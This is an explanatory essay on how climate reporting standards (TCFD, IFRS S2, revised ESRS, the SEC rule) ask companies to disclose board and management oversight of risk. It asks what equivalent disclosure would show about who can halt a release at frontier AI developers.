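# Board oversight disclosure in climate reporting and its equivalent for AI developers

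## Boards, managers and the reasons to disclose how they oversee risk

A governance disclosure is a public statement of who in a company oversees a given risk, how information about it reaches them and what they decide. Climate change made such statements common. Since 2017, international recommendations have called for companies to describe what their directors and executives do about it. The companies that build the most capable AI models have no common format for equivalent statements, though some of the harms they warn of would fall on people with no ownership stake in them. Understanding either kind of statement takes some knowledge of how a company divides power.

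### Directors and executives

A board of directors is the group legally responsible for directing a company. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, which applies to companies incorporated in that US state, a corporation's business "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". The directors of large companies could not run the business themselves, because they meet a limited number of times a year and many have other jobs. They appoint a chief executive, whom they can also dismiss, to manage it under their direction. The chief executive and the other senior executives (together, management) run the company day to day and report to the board.

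The practice note *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) explains that shareholders provide a company's money but directors control it, so the directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to protect the company and act in its stockholders' best interests. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2015), a non-binding guide that ministers last revised in 2023, divides these duties into care, which means acting diligently and on full information, and loyalty to the company and all its shareholders. Shareholders influence the board mainly by voting. In Delaware, the holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove any director, or the whole board, without giving a reason, though a company can make that harder, for instance by staggering its directors' terms.

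According to the OECD, a board's jobs include reviewing strategy, budgets and major spending, choosing and replacing top executives, aligning their pay with the company's longer-term interests, ensuring the integrity of the accounts, and overseeing how the company handles risk. Some countries divide these jobs between a supervisory board with no executives and a management board made up entirely of executives. Others, including the United States, have a single board of executives and outside directors.

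### Overseeing a risk and managing it

Managing a risk means acting on it, for example by testing, repairing, insuring or turning a customer away. Overseeing it means deciding how much of each kind of risk the company will accept and who is responsible for it, and checking that the arrangements work. At a chemicals company, the plant managers schedule the valve inspections and decide when a leak is bad enough to stop production. The directors decide what chance of a serious accident they will tolerate, ask to see the inspection results, and replace the chief executive if the results are poor. If the directors scheduled the inspections themselves, nobody above them would notice if the inspections lapsed.

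The division of responsibility between boards and managers varies in practice. Boards commonly stay involved in very large decisions, such as acquisitions, and a company may or may not treat the release of a dangerous product as one of them. The OECD notes that some companies have found it useful to write down which responsibilities the board takes on and which management is accountable for. Where a company has not done so, an outsider cannot tell whether the directors approved a decision, heard about it afterwards or never heard about it.

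Oversight also depends on what the directors know, and most of that comes from the people they oversee. The OECD notes that non-executive directors typically have less access to information than managers do. The Delaware Code protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers. This is sensible, since no director could check everything, but it means that a board can act properly while relying on management's account. The OECD's remedies are direct access to people such as the internal auditor and the head of risk, and outside advice at the company's expense. It adds that where a company relies on complex risk models, directors should be made aware of the models' possible shortcomings.

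### Committees and independent directors

A board committee is a small group of directors who handle a subject that needs more attention than the full board can give it. Most countries have binding rules for an audit committee, which oversees the accounts and the auditors. Committees on pay and director nominations are also common, and financial companies are often required to have a risk committee. Some boards have added a sustainability committee whose subjects include climate. The OECD sees some value in separating risk from audit, partly because audit committees can become overloaded.

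Board committees with the same name can have very different powers. In Delaware, a committee can consist of a single director and can exercise the board's full authority over the company's business, as far as the board's resolution or the company's bylaws allow. It cannot change the bylaws or approve most matters that the statute reserves for a shareholder vote. The OECD, by contrast, describes committees as having monitoring and advisory roles, with the whole board still responsible for its decisions. Real committees fit both descriptions, so two companies could each report a "safety committee" when one committee can block a product and the other can only give advice about it. The document that set up the committee defines its powers, which is a good reason for the OECD's advice that boards disclose each committee's mandate, members and working procedures.

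A director counts as independent if they have no tie to the company likely to bias their judgement. The usual tests rule out employees, close relatives of executives, people with significant business ties to the company, and anyone it pays beyond a director's fee. Many countries also limit how long a director can serve and still count as independent. Owning shares does not disqualify a director, although representing a controlling shareholder may. The OECD expects independent directors to matter most where the interests of managers and the company may diverge, as they can over executive pay, succession or a takeover. The launch of a profitable but risky product is arguably a similar case, since the executives' bonuses and reputations may depend on it.

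A director can pass every test of independence without understanding the risk in question, because the tests concern only the director's ties. Boards often decide for themselves which of their members qualify as independent, so the OECD wants them to name those directors and give the criterion they used. A majority of independent directors may matter less if the chief executive chairs the meetings, and the OECD regards separating the roles of chief executive and chair as good practice.

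### Why outsiders ask for a description

Boards meet in private, so outsiders have to judge directors by what they can see of the company, such as its products, its earnings and some of its failures. This works tolerably well for frequent losses, because if a bank's borrowers keep defaulting, its board is probably not paying enough attention to lending. It hardly works at all for rare and severe events, since ten years without a disaster could be due to careful oversight or to luck. A description of how the board oversees risk is a poor substitute for watching it do so, but outsiders can read the description before anything goes wrong.

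A description of how a board oversees a risk helps outsiders judge whether the risk gets attention. They can see whether any director is responsible for it, how often the board discusses it, and whether the managers who report on it have a reason to play it down. A good description also names the responsible directors, so that if the risk materialises, shareholders know whom to vote against and a regulator or journalist knows whom to question. The OECD recommends disclosing much of this information. It says companies should disclose how authority is divided between shareholders, board and management, and it also favours publishing committee charters, each director's qualifications and other posts, and attendance records.

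The OECD also holds that experience shows disclosure powerfully influences how companies behave. This is plausible, because a company that has to write down who oversees a risk may find that nobody does, and appoint someone rather than publish the gap. It may equally appoint someone just to have something to publish. Readers cannot tell these cases apart from the description alone, because the company writes it. The OECD also accepts that companies can withhold information that would endanger their competitive position, unless investors need it.

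Companies usually have to report only what is material, which in one common definition means whatever a reasonable investor would consider important. This suits shareholders but works less well for everyone else, since a harm that falls entirely on people with no stake in the company may never reduce its value.

### The climate task force

Climate reporting turned the general case for disclosure into specific questions. The G20's finance ministers and central bank governors had asked the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, to review how the financial sector could take account of climate change. In 2015 the FSB set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). According to the TCFD's *Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures Overview* (2022), its 31 members, led by Michael Bloomberg, came from investors, insurers,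 large companies, accounting and consulting firms and rating agencies, and they published their recommendations in June 2017. The recommendations cover governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. The governance part makes two requests, one about the board and one about management, and the task force encouraged all organisations to answer them, whether or not they considered climate change to be material. On 26 June 2023 the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), an independent private-sector body, issued its own climate standard, IFRS S2, according to the FSB's *Progress Report on Climate-Related Disclosures* (2023). The TCFD disbanded that October. The IFRS Foundation, the ISSB's parent, took over the monitoring of companies' climate reporting and states that the ISSB's standards fully incorporate the TCFD recommendations.

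### The companies that build frontier AI

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's SB 53, a 2025 law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A covered developer counts as large if it and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The causes it covers include expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control.

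In both climate and AI, much of the harm would fall outside the company. But a company's emissions build up through thousands of ordinary decisions, while the danger from an AI model depends heavily on a few easily identified ones: whether to train it, whether to use it internally, and whether to release it and with what safeguards. Decision authority, the power to approve, delay, stop or overrule a specific decision like these, therefore matters more for AI developers.

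Some developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are public benefit corporations (PBCs), a type of for-profit company. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit stated in its certificate of incorporation. Directors do not owe this duty to members of the public, and they can meet it with any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could have approved. Shareholders can sue over the balance only if they together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The company must report to its shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but it need not share the report with anyone else unless its certificate or bylaws require it.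 A PBC's board can therefore put safety ahead of profit, but outsiders get very little help in finding out whether it did.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks from its models and what it will do about them. METR, a research group, introduced the concept in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the frameworks from the first one that September. Sixteen companies committed to such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve had published one. A typical framework sets capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and lists the tests and safeguards that go with them. Nine of the twelve include conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight include conditions for halting its development. SB 53 now requires large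 developers to publish a framework that also describes their internal governance practices. The frameworks change quickly, and METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's from 2026 alone.

Someone has to decide that a model has crossed a threshold and order a halt, but the frameworks give little detail on who. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% overall and 20% for governance, and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. These scores rate documents, so a company with sound but unwritten practices would score badly and one with empty promises could score well. Immature science is still a poor excuse for the low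 governance scores, because a company that copied the best governance commitment its peers had made on each criterion would have scored 75%, well above the equivalent figure for any other part of the frameworks.

Frameworks that name a decider vary widely in whom they name. In the excerpts that METR collected, Naver, a South Korean internet company, leaves the final decision to its board or the risk management committee. At Cohere, a Canadian developer, the chief executive has delegated the final decision on whether a product is ready to the chief scientist, so it stays within management. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, has a "Frontier AI Governance Board", whose name suggests oversight by directors, but its four members are all managers, including the general counsel and the head of technology risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have more unusual bodies. The board of OpenAI's nonprofit has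 a Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects a majority of its directors. It isn't clear from these names who can stop a release either. If an AI developer had to describe the roles of its board and managers as climate reporters do, what would readers learn about who decides?

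## What climate reporting standards ask about board and management oversight

The TCFD's two governance requests, about the board's oversight and management's role, are one sentence each. TCFD's *Implementing the Recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures* (2021) gives more detail, listing points that companies "should consider including" in each answer. The IFRS Foundation's *Comparison IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures with the TCFD recommendations* (2023) notes that this guidance is not part of the formal recommendations. A company can therefore write a few lines about its board and managers, skip every point in the guidance, and still claim to follow the TCFD.

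The task force wanted these answers so that investors, lenders and insurers could judge whether directors and managers give material climate issues enough attention. It asked companies to include them in the annual financial filing, put them through the same internal review as the accounts, and explain any omissions.

### What the TCFD asks about the board

Under climate reporting guidance, a company should describe how its directors and board committees hear about climate issues, and how often. This helps a reader judge whether the board could learn of a problem in time to act on it. A board that gets a quarterly report from the person who runs the plants is more likely to do so than one that sees a single presentation a year from the communications department. But the company need not describe what the reports contain, so a quarterly report that leaves out bad news can still satisfy the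 guidance.

In its longest point, the TCFD asks whether directors consider climate when they review strategy, major plans, risk policies, annual budgets and business plans, when they set performance objectives and monitor results, and when they oversee large capital spending, acquisitions and divestitures. These are mostly decisions that commit money. An electricity company that builds a gas plant may be stuck with it for thirty years, so it is too late for the board to discuss climate after approving the plant. The word "whether" weakens the guidance, because a company can truthfully answer yes if somebody mentioned carbon prices at a budget meeting, and it need not say what difference the remark made.

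The guidance also covers how the board monitors progress against climate targets. The current executives will have left long before a 2050 target comes due, so readers need to know whether anyone checks the figures in the meantime. A company without climate targets has little to report here.

### What the TCFD asks about management

The TCFD asks companies to say whether they have given climate responsibilities to particular managers or management committees. If so, they should also say whether those managers or committees report to the board or a board committee, and whether they assess climate risk, manage it or do both. The title "head of climate" doesn't tell a reader whether the person can change what a factory burns or only compiles the annual report. The reporting line matters because a manager who reaches the directors only through the chief executive depends on the chief executive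 to pass on unwelcome findings. The TCFD also asks for a description of the organisational structure, which should let a reader trace that line.

Companies should also describe how managers learn about and monitor climate issues. This matters because the board's information is rarely better than management's. If nobody at a food company collects data on water shortages among its suppliers, the directors will not learn about them from their quarterly report.

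The TCFD revised its guidance in October 2021, and its summary of the revisions lists "Governance: no changes". Most of the new material concerned emissions, targets and financial effects. The revised guidance does include one metric related to governance, the proportion of executive pay linked to climate considerations. The TCFD reasoned that pay policies may give some insight into oversight and accountability. It listed pay among seven categories of metric that it thought applied to all organisations, though it said its guidance had covered these categories since 2017. Unlike the two governance disclosures, the pay figure remained subject to materiality, so a company could omit it if it judged that investors would not need it.

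### What IFRS S2 added

Since the TCFD disbanded, the ISSB's standards have become the usual reference. PRI, an international investor network, compared draft climate rules with the TCFD recommendations, then used the ISSB's standards as the baseline for the final rules. The ISSB's *IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures* (2023) replaces the TCFD's "should consider including" with "shall disclose", but it binds companies only where a national authority adopts it.

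A company applying IFRS S2 must identify the body or individual responsible for overseeing climate risk. It must also explain how terms of reference, mandates, role descriptions and related policies reflect that responsibility. A committee that took up climate informally will have no such document to cite, so the disclosure helps readers see whether oversight was formally assigned.

The requirement on skills covers only the procedure for assessing them. The company must explain how the overseeing body "determines whether appropriate skills and competencies are available or will be developed". A company could answer that its nominations committee reviews the directors' skills every year, without disclosing that the latest review found nobody who understood the subject.

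IFRS S2 also requires more detail than the TCFD about how the governance body oversees strategy, major transactions and risk management. The company must describe how the body takes climate into account in these areas, not just whether it does, and must say whether the body has considered trade-offs, such as a cheaper process that emits more. The company must also disclose whether and how its pay policies include climate metrics, and what percentage of executive pay for the period was linked to climate. It must disclose whether management's role is delegated to a specific manager or committee, how that person or committee is overseen, and whether managers use controls and procedures that support oversight.

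The TCFD's text is better than IFRS S2's in some places. IFRS S2's governance paragraphs do not mention annual budgets and have no separate line on how managers learn about climate issues. More importantly, the TCFD wanted governance disclosures from every company, whether or not climate was material to it, whereas the ISSB's *Basis for Conclusions on IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures* explains that a company need not disclose immaterial information even where the standard otherwise requires it. A company that decides climate will not affect its prospects may therefore never have to disclose who made that decision.

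The ISSB received 690 comment letters and survey responses on its draft standard, more of them from companies that prepare reports than from any other group. Almost all respondents agreed with the governance proposals. The companies may already have had good answers, but it seems at least as likely that they saw no questions that would be awkward to answer. The ISSB's December 2025 amendments to the standard concerned greenhouse gas emissions rather than governance.

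### The simplified European standards

In the European Union, the law requires large companies to report under the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS). The EU has recently cut back the standards and the number of companies that must use them. A trade notice, INC's *EU* (2026), gives the new thresholds as more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026) contains the simplified standards. EFRAG, an association that advises the Commission on reporting, submitted a draft in December 2025 with 61% fewer mandatory datapoints. The Commission adopted a modified version on 3 July 2026. The European Parliament and the Council did not object before the scrutiny period ended on 4 September, according to the law firm Linklaters (2026). *Navigating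 the revised ESRS* (2026), by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, gives 10 November 2026 as the date of entry into force. Companies must use the new version from the 2027 financial year, and those already reporting can choose it for 2026.

EFRAG's *ESRS 2 General Disclosures* (2026) sets out the governance requirements. They cover every sustainability topic that is material to the company, which may include climate, and they extend to the company's impacts on people and the environment. IFRS S2, by contrast, covers harm to outsiders only to the extent that it could affect the company's prospects or its investors' decisions.

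A company must disclose the expertise of its governing bodies and how they judge whether it is sufficient. This requirement is stronger than the ISSB's, but the accompanying notes count any expertise that the bodies "directly possess or have access to", so a contract with a consultant might be enough. The company must also disclose the percentage of board members who are independent. If it links the pay of members of these bodies to sustainability, it must disclose the share of their variable pay that depends on sustainability. The wording on strategy, transactions and trade-offs closely follows IFRS S2.

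The 2023 version of ESRS 2 required companies to disclose whether, by whom and how often their governing bodies were informed about material impacts, risks and opportunities, which climate reporting had asked for since 2017. It also required a list of those that the bodies had addressed during the year. The simplification removed both requirements. The revised governance requirements still mention informing these bodies only about the views of affected stakeholders, such as workers. The removal may reflect the Commission's stated aim of favouring numbers over narrative text where possible, since most of what a company can disclose about its board is narrative.

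| Subject | TCFD guidance | IFRS S2 | Revised ESRS 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the overseeing body | Not listed separately | Yes | Yes |
| Written mandate | No | Yes | Yes, in overview |
| How and how often the board is informed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Skills | No | How the body judges them | What they are and how the bodies judge them |
| Strategy and large transactions | Whether considered, including budgets | How considered, and whether trade-offs were | How considered, and whether trade-offs were |
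| Targets | How the board monitors progress | How the body oversees their setting and monitors progress | How the bodies oversee their setting and monitor progress |
| Pay | Share of executive pay, as a metric, if material | Use in pay policies, and share of executive pay | Share of variable pay, where such schemes exist |
| Managers | Responsibilities, reporting lines, information, monitoring | Delegated role, oversight of it, controls | Mainly those who sit on the governing bodies |
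| Matters not delegated | No | No | Yes, by topic |
| Power to stop a decision, and its past use | No | No | No |

### The American proposal on directors' expertise

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies disclose, proposed asking about skills more directly. Its draft climate rule of March 2022 would have required a company to disclose whether any of its directors had expertise in climate-related risks, and to describe that expertise. Describing its nominations procedure would probably not have met this requirement.

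Many commenters objected that companies would feel pressure to recruit climate specialists, that there were too few of them, and that boards need people who can weigh many kinds of risk against each other. The SEC dropped the requirement from the final rule, which it adopted in March 2024 by three votes to two, as part of a broader move towards less prescriptive governance disclosures. It also dropped the proposed disclosure of how often the board discusses climate. The final rule still required companies to describe the board's oversight, name any responsible committee, and explain how directors are informed and how they oversee progress on any target or transition plan that the rule required the company to disclose. It kept expertise as a suggested subject of disclosure for the managers responsible for climate risk. Under this approach, a board can supervise specialists without having one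 as a member, which is reasonable if the directors can tell when the specialists are wrong.

The SEC suspended the rule in April 2024, before any company had to comply, while states and business groups challenged it in court. In March 2025, under new leadership, the SEC voted to stop defending the rule. That September, the appeals court put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or resumed defending it. The rule remained formally in place, but no company had to comply with it.

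### A vague answer and a specific one

Tarn Cement is an invented company that runs four kilns. Its first attempt at a governance disclosure resembles many real ones:

> The board has ultimate responsibility for climate-related risks and opportunities and receives regular updates. We include climate considerations in our strategy and decisions, and the board monitors progress towards our net-zero ambition. Senior management leads implementation, supported by a cross-functional working group.

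After an investor complains, the company tries again:

> The sustainability committee, made up of three non-executive directors, oversees climate risk under written terms of reference. The head of sustainability reports to it every quarter, and its chair reports to the full board twice a year. This year the board used a carbon price of €90 a tonne when it reviewed our five-year plan and a proposal for a €210 million kiln. It approved the kiln, accepting that this makes our 2030 emissions target harder to reach. The committee checks emissions against the target each quarter, and we missed this year's milestone by 4%. The head of sustainability works under the chief operating officer and receives fuel and emissions data from each plant every month. One committee member is a former kiln engineer. A tenth of each executive's annual bonus depends on emissions.

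The table marks both answers against the TCFD's points and then against the ISSB's additions.

| Point | Vague answer | Specific answer |
|---|---|---|
| How and how often the board is informed | No. "Regular" could mean yearly | Yes |
| Strategy, budgets and large spending | Barely. A claim without an instance | Mostly. Nothing on annual budgets or acquisitions |
| Progress against targets | Barely. No method or figures | Yes, including a miss |
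| Managers' responsibilities and reporting lines | No. "Senior management" could be anyone | Mostly. A post and two reporting lines, but few duties |
| How managers are informed | No | Yes |
| How managers monitor the issue | No. A working group is not a method | Partly. Nothing on what they do with the data |
| Mandate (IFRS S2) | No | Partly. The terms exist, but their content is missing |
| Skills (IFRS S2) | No | Partly. One director's background, but no judgement of whether it is enough |
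| Trade-offs (IFRS S2) | No | Yes |
| Pay (IFRS S2) | No | Partly. A share of the bonus, not of total pay |

The two answers differ mostly in content, since the second is only about three times as long as the first. The second contains facts that someone could show to be false, such as quarterly meetings or a carbon price of €90. An investor who doubts them can ask for the committee's calendar or the kiln proposal. Nobody could disprove the claim that Tarn Cement has "embedded" climate considerations in its decision-making. The second answer is also more embarrassing to publish, because it admits a missed milestone and a decision that will make the target harder to meet. The TCFD's recommendations allow either answer, because the points that separate them are optional.

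### Who can stop a decision

Even the better answer omits some of what a reader would most want to know about the kiln. The board approved it, but the answer doesn't state whether the sustainability committee could have refused it, whether the head of sustainability advised against it, or whether the board has ever turned down a project on climate grounds. Tarn Cement isn't evading anything by omitting these details, because none of the standards calls for them.

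In the TCFD's guidance, directors review, guide, consider, set objectives, monitor and oversee, while managers assess, manage and monitor. The guidance does not mention a power to reject, delay or stop anything. The ISSB comes a little closer to covering such powers by asking about mandates, because a committee's terms of reference may contain a veto and a thorough company might mention it. But the company only has to explain how those documents reflect the committee's responsibilities, and a committee can be responsible for overseeing an investment programme that it has no power to halt.

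The revised European standard comes closest, because it requires a company to indicate any impacts, risks and opportunities that its governing bodies address directly "without delegating key decision to other bodies or to management". This would distinguish a board that decides climate matters itself from one that leaves them to others. However, companies report this by topic, so a reader might learn that the governing bodies handle climate without learning who decides on a particular kiln. The standard also groups "administrative, management and supervisory bodies" together, so when a company with two boards reports that these bodies address a matter directly, the executives on the management board may be deciding it without the outside directors.

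None of the texts calls for an example of a board using its authority. IFRS S2 requires companies to report progress on earlier plans and performance against targets, but a missed target doesn't show whether the board objected unsuccessfully or never objected. The list of matters addressed, which the EU has now removed, would have shown that a subject reached the board, but not what the board decided.

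IFRS S2 does not require a company to disclose who can stop an investment. The ISSB's general explanation for its approach is that the standard "does not prescribe how entities should manage their businesses", but that cannot explain this omission, because a company could disclose who has this power without changing who has it. A likelier reason is that no single veto controls a company's emissions. Investors can also follow total emissions from year to year to see whether the board's oversight is having any effect.

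## How companies answered the governance questions

The TCFD's final report, the *2023 Status Report* (2023), covers 1,365 large listed companies in eight industries. For the 2022 fiscal year, 64% of them described how the board oversees climate issues, and 44% described management's role. Software produced these figures by searching the companies' reports for matching text, so a vague answer counted as much as a precise one.

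### How many companies answered

| Share of companies reporting | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board oversight | 39% | 56% | 64% |
| Management's role | 23% | 37% | 44% |

The TCFD recommends eleven disclosures. Over these two years, reporting on board oversight rose by 25 percentage points, and reporting on climate risks and opportunities rose by 26, the largest increase. The share of companies that made at least five of the eleven went from 18% to 58%. Only 4% made all eleven, mainly because just 11% explained how their strategy would hold up under different climate scenarios.

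Many more companies described the board's role than management's, which is odd because directors get most of their information from managers. Some of these boards may have had no manager reporting to them on climate. But it is also easier to write a sentence about the directors than to explain which manager does what.

The answers varied a lot by region, industry and size. These are the figures for 2022:

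| Group | Board oversight | Management's role |
|---|---|---|
| **Region** | | |
| Europe | 71% | 60% |
| North America | 65% | 42% |
| Asia Pacific | 62% | 33% |
| Latin America | 53% | 34% |
| Middle East and Africa | 45% | 22% |
| **Industry** | | |
| Energy | 76% | 57% |
| Materials and buildings | 71% | 46% |
| Transportation | 70% | 44% |
| Insurance | 65% | 44% |
| Consumer goods | 58% | 32% |
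| Banking | 57% | 40% |
| Agriculture, food and forest products | 57% | 39% |
| Technology and media | 43% | 32% |
| **Market value** | | |
| Above $12.3 billion | 80% | 60% |
| $3.2 billion to $12.3 billion | 65% | 44% |
| Below $3.2 billion | 49% | 27% |

Europe led North America by only 6 percentage points on board oversight but by 18 on management's role. The TCFD thinks Europe's long attention to climate reporting may explain its higher figures. EU law has required large companies to report on environmental matters since their 2017 financial year. Technology and media companies, a group that includes hardware makers and online platforms, came last on board oversight and tied for last on management's role. The TCFD suggests this is because climate change affects them less than it affects companies in industries such as oil. They were catching up, though, from 2020, when only 11% described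 board oversight.

These percentages are too high to represent listed companies in general. The TCFD had chosen the companies for their size, and it dropped any without English-language reports for all three years. For 2022 it also examined about 3,100 companies of all sizes. According to the FSB's summary of those results, 55% of the European companies and 44% of the North American ones described board oversight. Weighting each region's figure by its number of companies gives about 42% overall for board oversight and 26% for management's role. The figures for technology and media companies were 19% and 13%.

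### How the software counted answers

The TCFD used software to review the more than 19,000 reports it collected on the 1,365 companies, because people would have needed thousands of hours to read them. The software split the reports into millions of passages and tables, and a filter picked out those with words or phrases that might indicate a relevant disclosure. A language model then judged whether each of these passages matched one of the eleven recommendations. The model had learned from examples labelled by trained annotators, who used definitions written by climate reporting specialists.

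The review counted a company as having made a disclosure if a single paragraph in any of its reports for the year matched that disclosure. The TCFD acknowledges that the review "was not designed to assess the quality" of what companies wrote.

The bar was probably very low. The TCFD gives "Board of Directors also oversees climate-related issues" as an example of a phrase that the filter looked for. An invented company could turn it into a full answer:

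> The Board of Directors also oversees climate-related issues as part of its general responsibility for risk.

This sentence would pass the filter, and the language model would probably accept it too because it barely but truly describes the board's oversight. The company would get the same "yes" as one that published Tarn Cement's specific answer, even though its bland sentence doesn't tell readers whether the directors discussed climate at all that year.

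The software identified governance disclosures almost as accurately as human annotators did. The TCFD measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted passages that are correct with the share of correct passages that the software finds. The software scored 0.85 on board oversight and 0.86 on management's role, out of a possible 1, while the human annotators scored 0.88 on both. Because the TCFD had tuned the software to make false matches and missed matches about equally common, roughly 15% of the passages it accepted as board oversight did not belong there, and it missed a similar share of those that did.

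These errors matter more when the software counts companies instead of paragraphs. One wrongly accepted paragraph is enough to mark a company "yes", while a company that describes its board in three reports will rarely be missed. The published percentages are therefore more likely to be too high than too low. Large companies also tend to publish more text, which creates more chances for an accidental match, so part of the gap between large and small companies may come from these errors.

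The software also gave full credit for disclosures outside the annual financial filing, even though the TCFD had wanted them in that filing. In 2022, companies were on average four times more likely to put the recommended information in sustainability and annual reports than in financial filings, down from eight times in 2020.

### Why governance seemed to lag behind

For years, governance appeared to be the part of the recommendations that companies neglected most. The TCFD (2022) called it the least disclosed of the four parts in its previous status report, which used older software to review 1,434 companies. For fiscal year 2021, 29% of them described board oversight, up from 13% two years earlier, and 22% described management's role, up from 10%. Only the disclosure on climate scenarios had a lower rate, at 16%.

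The low rate of governance disclosure was puzzling, because a company can describe who oversees what without a climate model. The TCFD had surveyed about 200 organisations that prepare climate reports, and nearly three quarters rated both governance disclosures very or relatively easy. Over 80% rated the scenario disclosure difficult, so its low rate was less surprising.

The TCFD offered two possible reasons. Companies might have had trouble getting their directors and senior managers to agree to publish the information, or the software might have been bad at recognising it. Deloitte's *TCFD Status Report 2022* added that companies may describe their board elsewhere in the annual report without connecting it to climate. Trouble getting agreement would be the most worrying reason, because it would mean that the people whose oversight is in question can keep information about it out of the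 report.

The TCFD's figures depended heavily on the software it used. When it switched to a new program in 2023, its figure for board oversight in fiscal year 2021 rose from 29% to 56%, and its figure for management's role rose from 22% to 37%, even though nearly all the companies were the same. But its figure for climate risks and opportunities fell from 61% to 55%. By the new count, board oversight was the fourth most common of the eleven disclosures in each year from 2020 to 2022, and management's role was sixth in 2022.

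Companies were probably always more willing to discuss their boards than the early reports suggested. The new program's high accuracy scores on governance are a reason to prefer its figures, although nobody knows how many of the extra matches were informative. The TCFD warns against comparing results from the two programs. Doing so makes board oversight reporting appear to have more than doubled between 2021 and 2022, when the like-for-like rise was 8 percentage points.

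Disclosure grew whichever program was used to measure it. By the older software's count, 5% of 1,370 companies described board oversight in 2017 and 30% did in 2021.

### What the answers were worth

Investors and other users of climate reports had mixed views of the governance answers. According to Deloitte's account of the TCFD's survey of users, most respondents rated all eleven disclosures at least somewhat useful, but 17% considered board oversight not very useful or not useful at all. Only climate targets and emissions from a company's suppliers and customers rated worse, at 19% each. Preparers found the governance disclosures easy, which may be related.

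British regulators have read the answers more closely. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which sets the rules for companies listed in the UK, has required companies with a premium listing to report against the TCFD recommendations, or explain why not, for accounting periods starting from January 2021. In the FCA's July 2022 review of 171 companies, more than 90% said their disclosures were consistent with the recommendations on governance and risk management. That figure measures what companies claimed about themselves, so it is even weaker evidence of quality than a software match. The FCA found that some companies claimed consistency while disclosing very little. At the same time, the Financial Reporting Council, which oversees British accounting and auditing, examined 25 companies in more depth and asked for more specific detail and a better balance between risks and opportunities.

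Bingler, Kraus and colleagues used a language model to look for empty text in climate reporting. They trained the model, ClimateBERT, on thousands of sentences from climate disclosures, then used it on the reports of companies that publicly supported the TCFD. In *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking* (2022), they concluded that this support was mostly cheap talk and that companies chose to report mainly information that was not material.

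The same researchers later measured vagueness more directly in *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions, and Reputation Risk* (2024). They calculated the share of passages committing a company to climate action that contained nothing specific. Across 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020, companies that had joined voluntary disclosure initiatives tended to be vaguer, while those that investors had singled out for climate pressure tended to be more specific. The study covers climate commitments of every kind, so it does not directly show that governance answers are vague. It also cannot show that joining an initiative made a company vaguer, since companies with little to report may have joined for good publicity.

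The evidence from banks is somewhat more encouraging. In *Evaluating TCFD reporting*, Auzepy, Tönjes and colleagues examined reports by banks that had endorsed the TCFD, using a model that can sort text into detailed categories without labelled examples. The banks disclosed more after the recommendations came out, and more again after they endorsed them, though the extent of their reporting differed markedly. This is evidence that companies write more once they sign up, but the ClimateBERT results give reason to doubt that they also become more precise.

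### Reports since the ISSB took over

The IFRS Foundation (2024) published its first progress report after taking over monitoring from the TCFD. *Climate Disclosure Update* (Morrison, 2024) summarises the report's results for 3,814 listed companies in fiscal year 2023. Of these companies, 82% made at least one recommended disclosure, 44% made at least five, and 2–3% made all eleven.

The 44% is well below the TCFD's 58% for the year before, probably because the two figures cover different companies. In 2022, 25% of the TCFD's 1,365 large companies explained how climate fits into their overall risk management. The IFRS Foundation's figures for the same disclosure were 16% in 2022 and 18% in 2023, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Climate-related Disclosures by U.S.-based and Other Companies*. The largest increases in 2023 were 10 points for greenhouse gas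 emissions and 8 for climate metrics, so neither governance disclosure can have risen by more than 8. Disclosure of board oversight had risen by 17 points in 2021.

The ISSB's standards require more than the TCFD's recommendations, so companies that did well under the TCFD may struggle to meet them. The accounting firm EY examined 359 Singapore-listed companies that published sustainability reports for 2024. FutureCFO's *Most of SG-listed companies not prepared for sustainability reporting under ISSB standards* (2025) reports that EY judged most Singapore-listed companies unprepared for the ISSB's standards, even though 98% of those it examined met at least one TCFD recommendation. The TCFD made eleven recommendations, so meeting one is clearly a poor test of readiness.

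Early reports under the new standards suggest that companies set up committees first and left using them for later. Anthesis' *Early Insights into How Global Companies Are Interpreting ISSB Requirements in Practice* credits Australia's first group of reporters with setting up governance frameworks, identifying risks and modelling scenarios. Anthesis sees a larger opportunity now in connecting the disclosures to decisions. As a consultancy, it could earn fees from helping companies do that, so it has some reason to find the work unfinished. Still, its description fits the standards, which don't require companies to give an example of oversight changing a decision.

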